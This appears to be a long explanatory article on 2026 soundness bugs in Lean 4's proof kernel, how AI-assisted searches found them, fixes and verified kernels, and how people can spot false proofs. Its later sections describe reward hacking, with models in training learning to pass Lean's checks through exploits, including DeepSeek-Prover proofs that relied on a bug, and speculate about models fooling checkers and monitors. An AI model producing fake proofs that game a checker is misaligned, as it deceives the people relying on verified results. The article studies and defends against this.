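For #14807, nanoda did not help, since it accepted the original false proof too, as the Lean Language Reference records.

The August failure was in one way worse than the one in July. Kumar's disproof had to exploit two unrelated errors, one in each program, while in August a single line of attack was enough. The August case therefore gives more reason to doubt that two checkers are unlikely to fail together.

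Nanoda rejected both of the tests described above in the late November results, which suggests that it no longer has the bug. It also rejects the Lean Kernel Arena's test *proj-of-stuck-prop*, but this is weaker evidence. That false proof works only if particular hashes collide inside Lean's official kernel, so a program that computes its hashes differently could reject it while still confusing propositions with data. The other two tests do not depend on such collisions.

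### Errors underneath the kernel

Selsam's remaining find was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean runs. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count falls to zero. It stores the count as a 32-bit number, so an attacker could make the count overflow by creating an enormous number of references. The runtime might then free an object that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove `False`.

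The memory requirement probably comes from the size of the counter. A signed 32-bit number goes up to about 2.1 billion, and that many references at eight bytes each take about 17 gigabytes. The developers' fix freezes an object whose count overflows. Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, never had the problem.

Gopinathan had already found a different error in Lean's runtime in April. Gopinathan's blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes finding it by fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, which means running it on large numbers of unusual inputs. The error was a buffer overflow, in which a program goes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

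Lean also relies on GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that could make Lean accept a false statement in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. Lean's developers now require GMP 6.3.0 or newer. They also limited the whole numbers that the kernel computes to 128 megabytes each by default, which still allows about 300 million digits and should be enough for most people.

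### Hardening the kernel

Besides repairing the known bugs, Lean's developers made the kernel check more of its assumptions explicitly and check the types of temporary variables sooner. They also added checks for nested inductive types.

The most substantial new check, #14808, applies to the recursors that the kernel generates. It requires the output of each of a recursor's computation rules to have the type that the recursor is supposed to return. For natural numbers, the rule for `n + 1` passes `n` and the result already computed for `n` to a function that the user supplies. If a faulty rule passed only `n`, the output would be a function that still needs its second argument. That is a valid expression with a type, so checking only that the output has *some* type would miss the mistake.

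One of the August exploits relied on this kind of rule. Its recursor required four arguments at one step, but the rule supplied three. Fixing the faulty comparisons was enough to stop that exploit, but the new check should also stop someone who finds a different way to make the kernel generate such a rule.

The developers also keep old exploits as regression tests, which they can run on new versions to check that a repaired bug has not returned. The tests help developers of other checkers too. For example, rpylean, a checker written in Python, at first accepted the August exploit with the missing argument but rejected it in the Lean Kernel Arena's late November results.

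De Moura also writes that the Lean FRO is supporting outside experts who can find further bugs or develop new kernels. This support seems at least as important as the regression tests, which cover only known attacks.

### How many bugs are left?

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight confirmed soundness bugs in the kernel and the code around it. One came from Hulin, one from Kumar and six from Selsam. AI was involved in all eight, although it is unclear how much the model contributed to Kumar's discovery.

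The release notes for version 4.34.0, dated 14 September, highlight three soundness fixes, all already released in August (Lean, 2026). Trail of Bits published a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, but it does not add to the count of kernel bugs because the kernel was not at fault. No other well-publicised kernel bug appears to have emerged by early December, though the developers may have fixed a lesser-known one in an ordinary release.

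People found eight kernel bugs in a month because they started looking much harder, with much better tools, not because Lean 4's kernel got worse in July. The number of bugs found depends on both how many exist and how hard people look, so the contrast with Lean 3's clean record is less alarming than it seems.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a pond. They can fish twice with equal effort, without putting any fish back. If the first catch is 60 and the second is 30, each attempt probably caught about half the fish that were there, so the pond started with about 120 and has about 30 left. In general, if the catches are x and y, the estimated starting number is x² / (x − y).

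Selsam's two searches each found three confirmed soundness bugs. Because the counts are equal, the formula gives no finite estimate. It would also be reasonable to count the possible soundness bug from the first search and exclude the runtime error from the second, since it was not in the kernel proper. The counts would then be four and two, and the formula would give a total of eight, with two left to find. The searches also almost certainly differed in both effort and model capability. These numbers are far too small to show whether the kernel is nearly free of bugs or still has many.

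Kumar's exploit relied on a simple bug, a missing type check, whereas some of the August exploits needed carefully arranged hash collisions or 18 gigabytes of memory. This suggests that few simple bugs remained, since the models would presumably have found those first. But the nightly build of 1 August still accepted two of the later exploits, so the first search had left serious errors behind.

The kernel probably has few errors left that the models of summer 2026 could find quickly. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what stronger models will find, and new code can introduce new bugs.

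### Who gets to use the models first

De Moura expects AI systems to keep producing exploits like Kumar's. Gopinathan argues that the cost of finding security bugs is falling rapidly, and that most software was never built to withstand this much scrutiny. A proof checker's kernel is better able to withstand it than most software because it is fairly small and has a precisely defined job.

Lean's developers also have an advantage if they can use the strongest models before attackers do. Selsam searched with internal OpenAI models, so the Lean FRO could fix the bugs before most outsiders had access to anything similar. But this advantage depends on AI companies continuing to help. An attacker needs only one bug that the defenders have missed, and may have a strong model too.

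The advantage also benefits only people who update. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, still contained all three bugs that the developers fixed on 21 August. The release notes and public tests explain in detail how to exploit these bugs. That helps people who write other checkers, but it also makes it easier to fool anyone still running 4.33.0.

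## Proposals for a kernel that is smaller or itself proved correct

Searching a kernel for bugs makes it safer but does not prove that none are left. Paulson thinks systems like Lean give their kernels too much to do. Others have tried to prove kernels correct, and since October 2026 Lean has shipped with a checker that comes with a proof of correctness.

### Theorems as a protected type

The design Paulson prefers is about fifty years old. Robin Milner created the programming language ML for writing proof assistants, and gave it abstract types. Only one small part of a program can create members of an abstract type, and the rest of the program has to ask that part for them. In a proof assistant built this way, theorems are an abstract type and the rules of logic are the only functions that produce them. A drastically simplified kernel might offer the rest of the program just this:

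```
type theorem
assume       : statement → theorem
modus_ponens : theorem → theorem → theorem
```

The function `assume` takes a statement P and returns the theorem that P follows from P. The function `modus_ponens` takes two theorems, "if P then Q" and P, and returns the theorem Q. It stops with an error if the two theorems don't have these forms. A tactic can call these functions in any order but has no other way to get a theorem.

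Such a kernel doesn't need proof terms, which Paulson calls proof objects. It checks each step as it happens and can then discard it. Rechecking a theorem means running the source file again. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle work this way, and HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long.

### Theft and honest toil

Paulson also objects to what goes into the kernel. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1919 that postulating what we want has the advantages of "theft over honest toil". Lean postulates inductive types. When a user submits a definition, the kernel adds the type, its constructors and its recursor to what it accepts. HOL systems instead derive inductive types from a little logic and a basic theory of functions.

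The trees from earlier show how a derivation can work. For a set X, let F(X) be the set of nodes whose branches all belong to X. If X is empty, F(X) contains only the node with no branches. Adding elements to X never removes any from F(X), so F is monotone. A standard theorem then gives, within a large enough starting set, a smallest set T that contains F(T), which is the type of trees.

Induction on trees follows because T is the smallest set X that contains F(X). Suppose a node has some property whenever all its branches have it, and let S be the set of trees with that property. Then every node whose branches are all in S is also in S, so S contains F(S). S therefore contains T, so every tree has the property.

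The same method rules out the type `Bad`, whose constructor takes a function from `Bad` to `False`. Here F(X) would be the set of functions from X to the empty set. There is one such function if X is empty and none otherwise, so F shrinks as X grows. The proof that F is monotone fails, and the user gets an error message. Lean's kernel instead needs a special test to reject `Bad`, which everyone has to trust.

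Paulson's main point, which is correct, is that if the programmer who automates these derivations forgets a case, the worst result is a derivation that the kernel rejects. He advises people who care most about soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4, and concedes that Isabelle has had more bugs than either.

Kumar's exploit could not have worked in HOL Light, whose kernel has no code for nested inductive types. The logic is also too simple to express the exploit, because types take only other types as arguments. A user therefore cannot write `Labelled Tree 7` or hide a bad projection in place of the 7.

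### What proof terms are for

Paulson also blames proof terms for the size of the kernel, because only systems with proof terms seem to need everything in it.

This part of the argument is much weaker. Lean 3 also had proof terms. According to Arthur Adjedj's reading of its source code in Breitner's 2024 thread, its kernel did not handle nested inductive types, because Lean 3 translated them into simpler types before passing them to the kernel. Lean 4's developers could have kept both that translation and the proof terms.

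In his postmortem, de Moura doesn't mention Paulson but in effect replies to him by calling the isolation of the kernel from untrusted code one of the main advantages of proof terms. In Milner's design, the proof author's tactics run in the same program as the kernel, and only the programming language keeps them apart. If the language has a hole, a tactic can forge a theorem. With a proof term, the author's code can run on one computer and the kernel on another. This separation is why Hanson's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which relied on an impossible object in memory, failed once Comparator rebuilt the proof from text.

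Milner's design suits mathematicians who check their own work well, because they have no reason to attack the kernel. It suits the judge of an AI competition less well, because rechecking a submission means running the contestant's program next to the kernel.

Stored proofs also let readers choose a checker the author did not use. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people rushed to run it through a checker he had just created.

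Paulson could fairly answer that a HOL system can also record its steps when someone wants a separate check, without making everyone else store them. That would suit people who mostly check their own proofs. Lean's users would still have a reason to keep proof terms, and the question of what belongs in the kernel would remain open.

### Why Lean builds inductive types in

Paulson writes that he isn't sure why dependent type theories, the family of logics that includes Lean's, cannot derive such things from a more basic system. He supposes, correctly, that the reason is technical.

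A natural starting point is the W type, a very general type of trees defined by choosing the kinds of node and how many branches each kind has. The standard construction of the natural numbers represents zero as a node with no branches and a successor as a node with one. Hugunin points out in *Why not W?* that in intensional type theory, the sort that Lean uses, this construction does not even give the natural numbers their induction principle.

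The problem arises with zero. Each node carries a function that assigns a tree to each of its branches, and for zero this function has no inputs. In set theory there is only one such function, but in intensional type theory there are many ways to write it, and the basic rules do not make them all equal. A proof that a property holds for one version of zero therefore need not cover the others. Hugunin gives a refined construction whose induction principle is provable and computes as expected.

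Lean relies on its kernel to do a lot of computation. The proof that 17 + 18 = 35 was tiny because the kernel could compute the sum itself. If Lean derived the natural numbers from something else, the rules for computing with them might hold only as theorems, which a proof would have to cite at every step. HOL systems take these extra steps, doing arithmetic by applying theorems about binary numbers.

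More complicated types can also be derived. Avigad, Carneiro and Hudon (2019) showed how to represent a broad class of data types, including nested ones, as quotients of polynomial functors. A polynomial functor describes the possible shapes of a piece of data and the places where smaller pieces go, and a quotient treats some of the results as equal. They formalised this in Lean, outside the kernel. Isabelle uses a related method, bounded natural functors, for its own recursive types.

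Translating nested types worked less well in Lean 3. Adjedj suspected that its developers gave up the translation mainly because it was slow. When he tried one awkward definition in an online copy of Lean 3, it seemed to run forever. Carneiro called the old translation "both buggy and incomplete". This is still decent evidence for Paulson's approach, because the bug in Lean 3's translation froze the editor, while a bug in Lean 4's handling of nested types allowed a proof of `False`.

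Rocq's developers have made similar choices. *Understanding the Coq kernel*, a forum thread from when Rocq was still called Coq, explains that the kernel has built-in integers mainly for speed, although the older logic could have simulated them. It says much the same about a new kind of record, and warns that the implementation could still contain subtle bugs.

A careless recursive definition, such as f(n) = f(n) + 1, can cause a contradiction. According to the *Inductive Types* chapter of its manual, Lean already translates recursive functions into recursors before they reach the kernel, so the kernel needs no separate test that they terminate. Rocq's kernel does contain such a test, and Paulson attributes several of Rocq's soundness bugs to this area.

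Paulson's argument therefore doesn't require Lean to give up dependent types. A more modest change would keep simple inductive types in the kernel and derive the nested ones. Carneiro wrote in 2024 that he would love to see nested types removed from the kernel.

### Breitner's translation of inductive types

In the same thread, Breitner proposed a way to do this. His warm-up example replaced the natural numbers with lists of a dummy item, where zero is the empty list and the successor function adds an item. The kernel would check that the replacement's constructors and recursor have the right types and that the recursor still computes the same way. It could then treat the natural numbers as an ordinary definition.

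For the tree, Lean would first define `Tree` and `ListTree` together, as the kernel does internally, and then replace `ListTree` with the real `List Tree`. The complicated conversion would move to the elaborator, where a mistake can do no harm, and the kernel would only have to check the replacement.

Carneiro then showed how to simplify the types further, by replacing the two types that refer to each other with a single type whose members are each tagged as a tree or a list of trees. But he objected to changing how a type computes after other definitions have begun to use it, because this could make the kernel compute forever. He wanted a proof that any extension was sound, not just a feeling that "it seems like it should work".

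Breitner later built a separate checker, lean-inductive-models. It appears to use the same basic idea of translating inductive types into simpler ones and checking the result. Lean's developers still described it as new in the release notes of 21 August, so nobody could have relied on it in July.

It would probably have stopped Kumar's disproof. The checker ind-models on Breitner's Lean Kernel Arena, evidently the same program, rejects the test based on the July exploit. This is expected, because once the method turns a nested type into an ordinary definition, the checker has to examine the types of its constructors in full, including phantom arguments.

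The slowdown seems modest. In the Arena's late November results, ind-models took 36 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, about 7% more than the official kernel. Speed may therefore be a weaker reason to keep nested types in the kernel than it was at the time of Lean 3.

However, translating inductive types protects only against errors in how the checker handles them. Users still have to trust the rest of the checker, such as the code that decides whether two expressions are equal or whether a type is a proposition. Several of the August bugs were in that code.

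### lean4lean, an unfinished proof about a copy of the kernel

Carneiro's lean4lean aims instead to prove a kernel correct. The project contains a Lean kernel written in Lean, a formal account of Lean's type theory, and a proof, still in progress, that the kernel follows the theory. The kernel deliberately copies Lean's official one. In October 2024 Carneiro asked Lean's developers to announce every change to the official kernel so that he could maintain "a carbon copy of the C++ code".

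A kernel copied from the official one is a poor independent check on it, but the copying makes a correctness proof more useful, because an error that blocks the proof is likely to be in the official kernel too.

To finish the proof, Carneiro would have to show that whenever the kernel accepts an inductive type, every expression in its definition has a valid type. For the nested type in the July bug, `L (E w) b`, that includes the phantom argument `b`. The old code never checked `b`, so no proof of this could have succeeded.

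By July, the proof of lean4lean's correctness had not covered the recursors, so lean4lean still had the bug. Carneiro had been warning since 2024 that this might take a while. The Lean Kernel Arena's page for lean4lean shows that it now rejects all 97 invalid proofs. It also rejects seven valid ones, which is inconvenient but cannot make a false theorem look true.

Even a finished correctness proof of lean4lean would not rule out bugs that exist only in the official kernel, which is written in C++. Users could avoid this problem by running lean4lean itself, but they would then rely on the compiler and runtime used to run its Lean code.

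### Candle and the advantage of a small logic

Candle, the verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write, is the kind of checker Carneiro is aiming for. It combines both remedies, a small logic and a proof that the program is correct. Paulson recommends it as the ultimate choice for soundness. It is part of the project behind CakeML, a version of ML with a verified compiler.

Candle would not have accepted anything like Kumar's disproof, because its logic has no nested inductive types for the kernel to mishandle. However, it cannot check Lean files, so a Lean user would have to translate the theorem and everything it depends on into Candle's logic. For most research mathematics, that includes a large part of Mathlib. Someone would also have to check the translated statement, since an error there could turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

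People who trust Candle rely only on the computer it runs on, the consistency of higher-order logic, and the proof assistant that checked Candle's correctness proof. Candle is a good choice for a new project in higher-order logic, but it is little help to the many people whose proofs are already in Lean.

### con-leche, a Lean kernel proved consistent

The biggest advance for Lean itself came on 15 October, when de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean 4.35.0 includes con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Breitner writes that verified checkers were always clearly the real fix.

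The proof uses a model in set theory, following earlier work by Carneiro. A model interprets each Lean type as a set and the type's members as elements of that set. The statement `False`, which has no members, becomes the empty set. Claude proved that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model.

That would have stopped Kumar's disproof. If con-leche had accepted it, the term `boom`, which has type `False`, would be an element of the empty set. The same argument covers the August bugs in how the kernel compared expressions and recognised propositions, and any similar mistakes nobody has thought of yet. It also covers attacks that combine errors in two checkers, as Kumar's did, because con-leche's checking algorithm has no such error.

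A consistency proof alone doesn't make a checker useful, since a program that rejected everything would be consistent too. The Arena's late November results are therefore a helpful complement:

| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 97 | 150 | 34 minutes |
| ind-models | 97 | 150 | 36 minutes |
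| lean4lean | 97 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| con-leche | 94 (declined 3) | 144 (declined 6) | 17 minutes |
| con-ron | 94 (declined 3) | 144 (declined 6) | 10 minutes |

Con-leche declined to judge nine tests and made no errors on the rest. It was also twice as fast as the official kernel on Mathlib, so users don't have to accept a slower kernel to get one that is proved correct.

The table's last entry, con-ron, addresses a remaining weakness. Con-leche's proof is about its source code, but a computer runs the compiled program, with Lean's runtime and its library for large numbers. The overflowing memory counter that Selsam found in August was in that layer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. A false proof that exploited Lean's runtime would be very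 unlikely to fool the Rust program as well.

### What people still have to trust

The proof about con-leche is itself a Lean proof, and the official kernel checked it. This is somewhat circular, because a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. That possibility is a little less far-fetched than it would be with a human author, because an AI system wrote the proof. But other checkers, including nanoda, lean4lean and ind-models, accept the Arena's 669-megabyte test file named con-leche, which is apparently an export of the project, so an error would have to get past them too.

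The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no consistent system as strong as Lean can prove its own consistency.

In *Why don't you use dependent types?*, Paulson (2025) recalls pressing the inventor of AUTOMATH, an early proof checker, on how anyone knew that its rules were right. Paulson received a 300-page book on the formal properties of the language, which wasn't the answer he wanted. The same question about Lean now has a fairly direct answer. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that Lean's theory can prove a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, such as the Collatz conjecture, exactly when standard set theory with an added axiom about very large sets can prove it. A mathematician who accepts this version of set theory therefore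 has no further reason to doubt Lean's rules on a question like Collatz.

The verified checkers help only if users run them. Lean's new command `lake check` rechecks a project in a sandbox, using only the official kernel by default. Con-leche and con-ron run only if the user adds `--paranoid`. They are fast enough that it would make sense to run at least one of them by default.

Finally, *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that an external checker needs a parser to read the exported file and a pretty printer to display the result, both outside the kernel. If either one garbles a statement, even a verified kernel can correctly approve a different theorem from the one the user reads.

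## How people can spot a false proof that the checkers accept

Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture. But Max, a formal-methods researcher who later bet money that a false proof would fool Lean experts, wrote that everyone who reviewed the project could tell it was cheating, and that Anthropic's Claude could too.

This account is second-hand, and Max neither names the reviewers nor says how long they took. De Moura's postmortem gives the dates of publication and of Gopinathan's bug report, but not who first noticed something wrong. The remark is still fairly credible because it weakens Max's side of the bet. The claim about Claude is harder to interpret, because a model can find a trick much more easily if the user already knows there is one and asks where it is.

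### What looked wrong

The disproof included no starting number that fails to reach 1. A genuine disproof without one would probably need a new idea about how the procedure behaves. Kumar's project contained no such idea and did not need one, because it had a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows.

The code was also strange, because a proof about halving and tripling whole numbers has no obvious need for a nested inductive type with a phantom argument. It has even less need for a metaprogram that builds such a type and sends it directly to the kernel.

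A reader who cannot follow the code could test the proof by changing the theorem. Suppose the procedure adds one to an odd number without tripling it first. Every starting number now reaches 1, because an odd number above 1 gets smaller within two steps (7 becomes 8, then 4). A genuine disproof of Collatz must fail after this change, because its conclusion is now false, but a disproof that derives its conclusion from `False` still works. A careful cheat could defeat the test by adding real lemmas about tripling, but a reader could then ask what those lemmas contribute.

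In July 2025, Sweeney brought Lean users an alleged proof of the conjecture that was easier to recognize as false. Within six minutes one of them pointed out that its statement was false because it didn't exclude zero, which never reaches 1. Six minutes later another reported 32 errors in the file. Ruben Van de Velde remarked that people could now dismiss such claims by pointing out that the code doesn't compile, but Kumar's code did compile.

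The conjecture's fame also helped, because anyone who claims to have settled Collatz can expect hard questions. Timothy Chow wrote in the forum thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) that Lean proofs of obscure lemmas in preprints are considerably harder to deal with systematically. An average referee would struggle even to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper. The same exploit in the proof of such a lemma might have gone unnoticed.

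### Ways to inspect a suspicious proof

Thomas, who took the other side of Max's bet, writes and reviews metaprograms for a living. He argues that metaprogramming, which let Kumar's project bypass the elaborator, also gives investigators many ways to examine a proof.

One way to spot a false proof is to write each definition out as ordinary source text and have Lean read it back in. The elaborator then rejects the bad type from Kumar's project, because it checks the phantom argument that the kernel skipped. A metaprogram could do this for every definition in a project and list the failures. The method should work on other bugs too. The first six errors that OpenAI's system found also required a metaprogram, so an exploit of one of them should fail or change when somebody writes it out as ordinary text and Lean reads it back in.

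An error in Lean's display tools can be another clue. The editor has a panel that shows definitions and lets users click on their parts. Thomas reports that the panel returns an error when someone tries to interact with the malformed definition, perhaps because the bad projection has no valid type to show. Display tools also have bugs, so such an error is only a reason to look more closely.

Investigators can also load the text file that Comparator exports into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it with their own metaprograms, without running the author's code. For example, they could trace everything the main theorem depends on, looking for a proof of `False` that has no assumptions. An attacker could hide such a proof inside a longer one, so a thorough search would also have to check the type of every part of every expression.

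If an exploit survives export, as Kumar's did, the exported file contains the evidence. If it doesn't survive, the proof normally fails in Comparator. The main exceptions are attacks on the tools themselves, such as a sandbox escape.

### The same inspections on millions of lines

Some AI-written projects are so large that they are hard even to run. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes how Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, in case it deleted his files, and quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

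Printing definitions and reading them back in also produces false alarms. Lean leaves out details when it prints an expression, and the elaborator cannot always recover them, so some legitimate definitions fail. If 1% of the legitimate items failed in a project with a million definitions and theorems, someone would have to review about 10,000 false alarms.

An odd feature in a proof can take an expert time to check even when nobody has cheated. In July 2025 the company Harmonic announced results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, with proofs that used native evaluation, which relies on compiled code. Kim Morrison reviewed the uses by hand and concluded that they were fine, though a bit scary because they triggered internal errors in Lean, according to Niels Voss in the thread that Rute started.

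The export file also grows with the project. De Moura mentions a repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem that has more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. He concedes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to such sizes. Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

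Searching the source for suspicious commands scales best. Thomas argues that the functions needed to bypass the elaborator have distinctive names, so a plain text search can often find them. But a large project may have many custom tactics that use the same functions for legitimate purposes. The obvious remedy is to have AI systems read the code. Claude's success with Kumar's project is encouraging, but human reviewers also found that cheat, so the result is little evidence of how well models would detect one that people miss.

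### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether a false proof would fool the Lean community for two days. Max wins if all of these things happen:

- Within one year of the announcement, somebody posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that turns out to be flawed.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining it and discuss it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum.
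- Despite this attention, it takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw.
- The flaw is either a subtle mistake in what the proof states or an exploit of a bug or vulnerability in Lean, broadly construed.
- The proof passes Comparator.

Otherwise Thomas wins. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

Kumar's disproof came before the bet, and it is unclear whether it would have met these terms. It could pass Comparator, and three days passed before Gopinathan's bug report. But the 48 hours are meant to measure how long experts look without finding the flaw, and the project may have had few readers at first. If Max is right about how easily reviewers could tell the disproof was false, it would probably have failed the 48-hour condition.

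The terms also leave out the worst outcome. If a false proof fools everybody until after the bet is over, Thomas wins.

### Does training on Lean reward cheating?

Max's main argument is about how companies train models to write proofs. A model attempts many proofs, Lean checks each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those Lean accepted. Lean is attractive for this because it can score huge numbers of attempts without human help. But if an exploit gets a false proof accepted, training rewards the exploit just as it would a valid proof.

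This matters more when the problems are harder. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 1 attempt out of 100 and happens to find an exploit in 1 out of 10,000. About 1% of the accepted attempts are then exploits, so the training mostly rewards valid proofs. If the problem is too hard for the model, or the statement is false, every accepted attempt is an exploit.

Something like this seems to have happened with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model built to write Lean proofs. According to Voss, Wang Jingting noticed in April 2025 that some of the proofs in the paper introducing the model were false and relied on a bug in Lean 4.9.0. The tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a theorem that fits, could fail and fill the gap with `sorry` without the usual warning. The command `#print axioms` would have exposed the gap. Within days, Lean users were discussing how to make training pipelines more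 robust.

This is decent evidence that models can learn to exploit Lean without being asked, but much weaker evidence that training will produce anything like Kumar's exploit. A model can find the `apply?` bug by accident while using an ordinary tactic, whereas Kumar's exploit used a metaprogram to send the kernel a malformed type with a mismatched projection hidden inside. Random attempts would almost never produce all of this together, and an incomplete exploit earns no reward, so a model would have to deliberately look for weaknesses in the kernel. By the summer of 2026 models could do this when asked, so Max's argument depends largely on whether they will also do it without being asked.

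Max wonders whether OpenAI's models found some of the summer's kernel bugs by cheating during training. De Moura's postmortem suggests that at least the first six came from a deliberate search for bugs.

Companies can make cheating harder by scoring proofs with Comparator and several kernels. Max's deeper worry is that a model might then learn only the subtlest exploits, and that a model trained to beat both Lean and the AI systems that monitor it could probably fool many people too. This could happen, but stricter checks also make exploits rarer, and training can't reward an exploit that the model never finds.

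Max and Thomas's terms cover any AI-generated proof, so Max could win if a person asked a model for a false proof and posted the result. The model arguably should have refused, but it would have done what the user wanted. A win would therefore not necessarily signal a serious case of misalignment (roughly, a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend), although Max and Thomas agree that it would. It would be much more worrying if someone asked for an honest proof and the model returned a fake one.

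The Collatz disproof is good evidence that a person working with AI can get a false theorem past Lean and a second checker. Kumar's instructions to the model are not public, so the disproof is not good evidence that models do this unprompted. By Max's own account, Kumar found the bug and used it to promote a company, which would make this a case of a person using an exploit on purpose. The DeepSeek proofs are far cruder but support Max's worry better.

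### Are exploits easy to see?

Thomas expects more soundness bugs and expects models to exploit them. He bets against Max because he thinks an exploit that the kernel accepts will usually look wrong in some other view of the same proof. He also argues that Lean has a limited number of places to hide an exploit, and that the community collectively understands almost all of them.

Kumar's disproof fits this argument well because it failed in both the elaborator and the editor's display. But the known exploits are a biased sample. Hanson and Trail of Bits published their false proofs to demonstrate bugs, so they had no reason to disguise them. A model generating a deceptive proof could run Thomas's inspections on its own drafts and keep only one that passed.

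Thomas thinks experts can audit a small project by hand quite well, but he also worries that they could miss a small exploit in 100 million lines of AI-written code. He admits that his analysis barely covers mistakes in the trusted statement, which Max can also use to win the bet.

### What has happened since September

No false proof that meets the terms appears to have emerged by early December. Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not qualify, because Trail of Bits announced the trick itself and Comparator rejects the proof under the usual settings. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, three have since been retracted over a sign error, but none of them had Lean code.

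Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. That is a serious objection to using the Lean proof to check the written one. But a Lean proof can differ from the written one and still be valid. To show that the Lean proof itself is wrong, Max would need to find an error in the Lean statement or an exploit in the proof.

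A closer case appeared on 4 December. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis used such a truncated difference in place of an exact equation, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks on Comparator's public website accepted the proof, correctly, because the misstated theorem is true. Testing the statement at 20 exposes the flaw, because it accepts 3 and 3 as a solution even though their sum is 6. This doesn't win Max the bet either, since Karazoupis explained the flaw on publication.

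Lean's new kernels have improved Thomas's chances. A false proof that only the official kernel accepts could still pass Comparator, but investigators can now run `lake check --paranoid` to see whether the other kernels reject it. That command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, which might otherwise lead to a wrong answer. On a project of ordinary size, all this should take far less than 48 hours.

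Max is therefore most likely to succeed with a subtle mistake in a long statement, which better kernels cannot catch. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which would take 56 hours to read at 100 lines an hour. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

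## What Lean's acceptance shows about an AI-written proof

When a company announces that its AI has proved a famous theorem and that Lean has checked the proof, a reader has three things to find out:

- Is the formal statement the intended one?
- Does the formal proof establish that statement?
- If there is a written argument as well, does it match the formal proof?

Kernel bugs like #14576 affect only whether the formal proof establishes the statement. People would still have to check the other two matters even if nobody ever found another bug in Lean.

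### The large formal proofs of 2026

Mathematicians used to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines, according to Hales, who led that project. In 2026 AI systems began turning papers and whole textbooks into formal proofs:

| Month in 2026 | Project | Lines of formal proof |
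|---|---|---|
| January | Large parts of a topology textbook (Urban) | 130,000 |
| March | Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (Math Inc.) | About 500,000, later cut to 200,000 |
| May | Large parts of 26 textbooks (Meta) | About 500,000 |
| September | Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 13 million |

In September OpenAI also published a Lean version of its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and in October Axiom Math published one for the classification of finite simple groups.

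At the Kepler project's pace, people would have needed about 520 years of work to write 13 million lines. This comparison makes the AI look more productive than it was, because it tends to write longer code than necessary, as the cuts to the sphere-packing proof show. But even a much shorter version would be too long for most mathematicians to read in full, so they need to know which parts to read.

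### Is it the right theorem?

Kevin Buzzard's November post on Xena lists four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. His example is a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is 3 or more. This version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement because it is well formed, and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

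A mistake that makes a statement false is fairly safe, since anyone who tries to prove the statement gets stuck. If the mistake instead makes the statement too easy, the proof goes through, which is much more dangerous. When an AI system keeps revising both the statement and the proof until Lean accepts them, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that make the statement too easy.

Karazoupis made one of these on purpose, with the misstated Goldbach conjecture that six kernel checks accepted. Because of truncated subtraction, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards. Karazoupis tested that answer with ordinary arithmetic on 999,998 targets, which is how many even numbers there are from 6 to 2,000,000. It was wrong for 999,997 of them, and the exception must be 6, since 3 + 3 = 6.

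This experiment shows that a misleading theorem can pass every kernel, but not how often that happens. The trick is also fairly easy to find here, because the statement is short and easy to test with numbers. It would be harder to find among thousands of lines of definitions.

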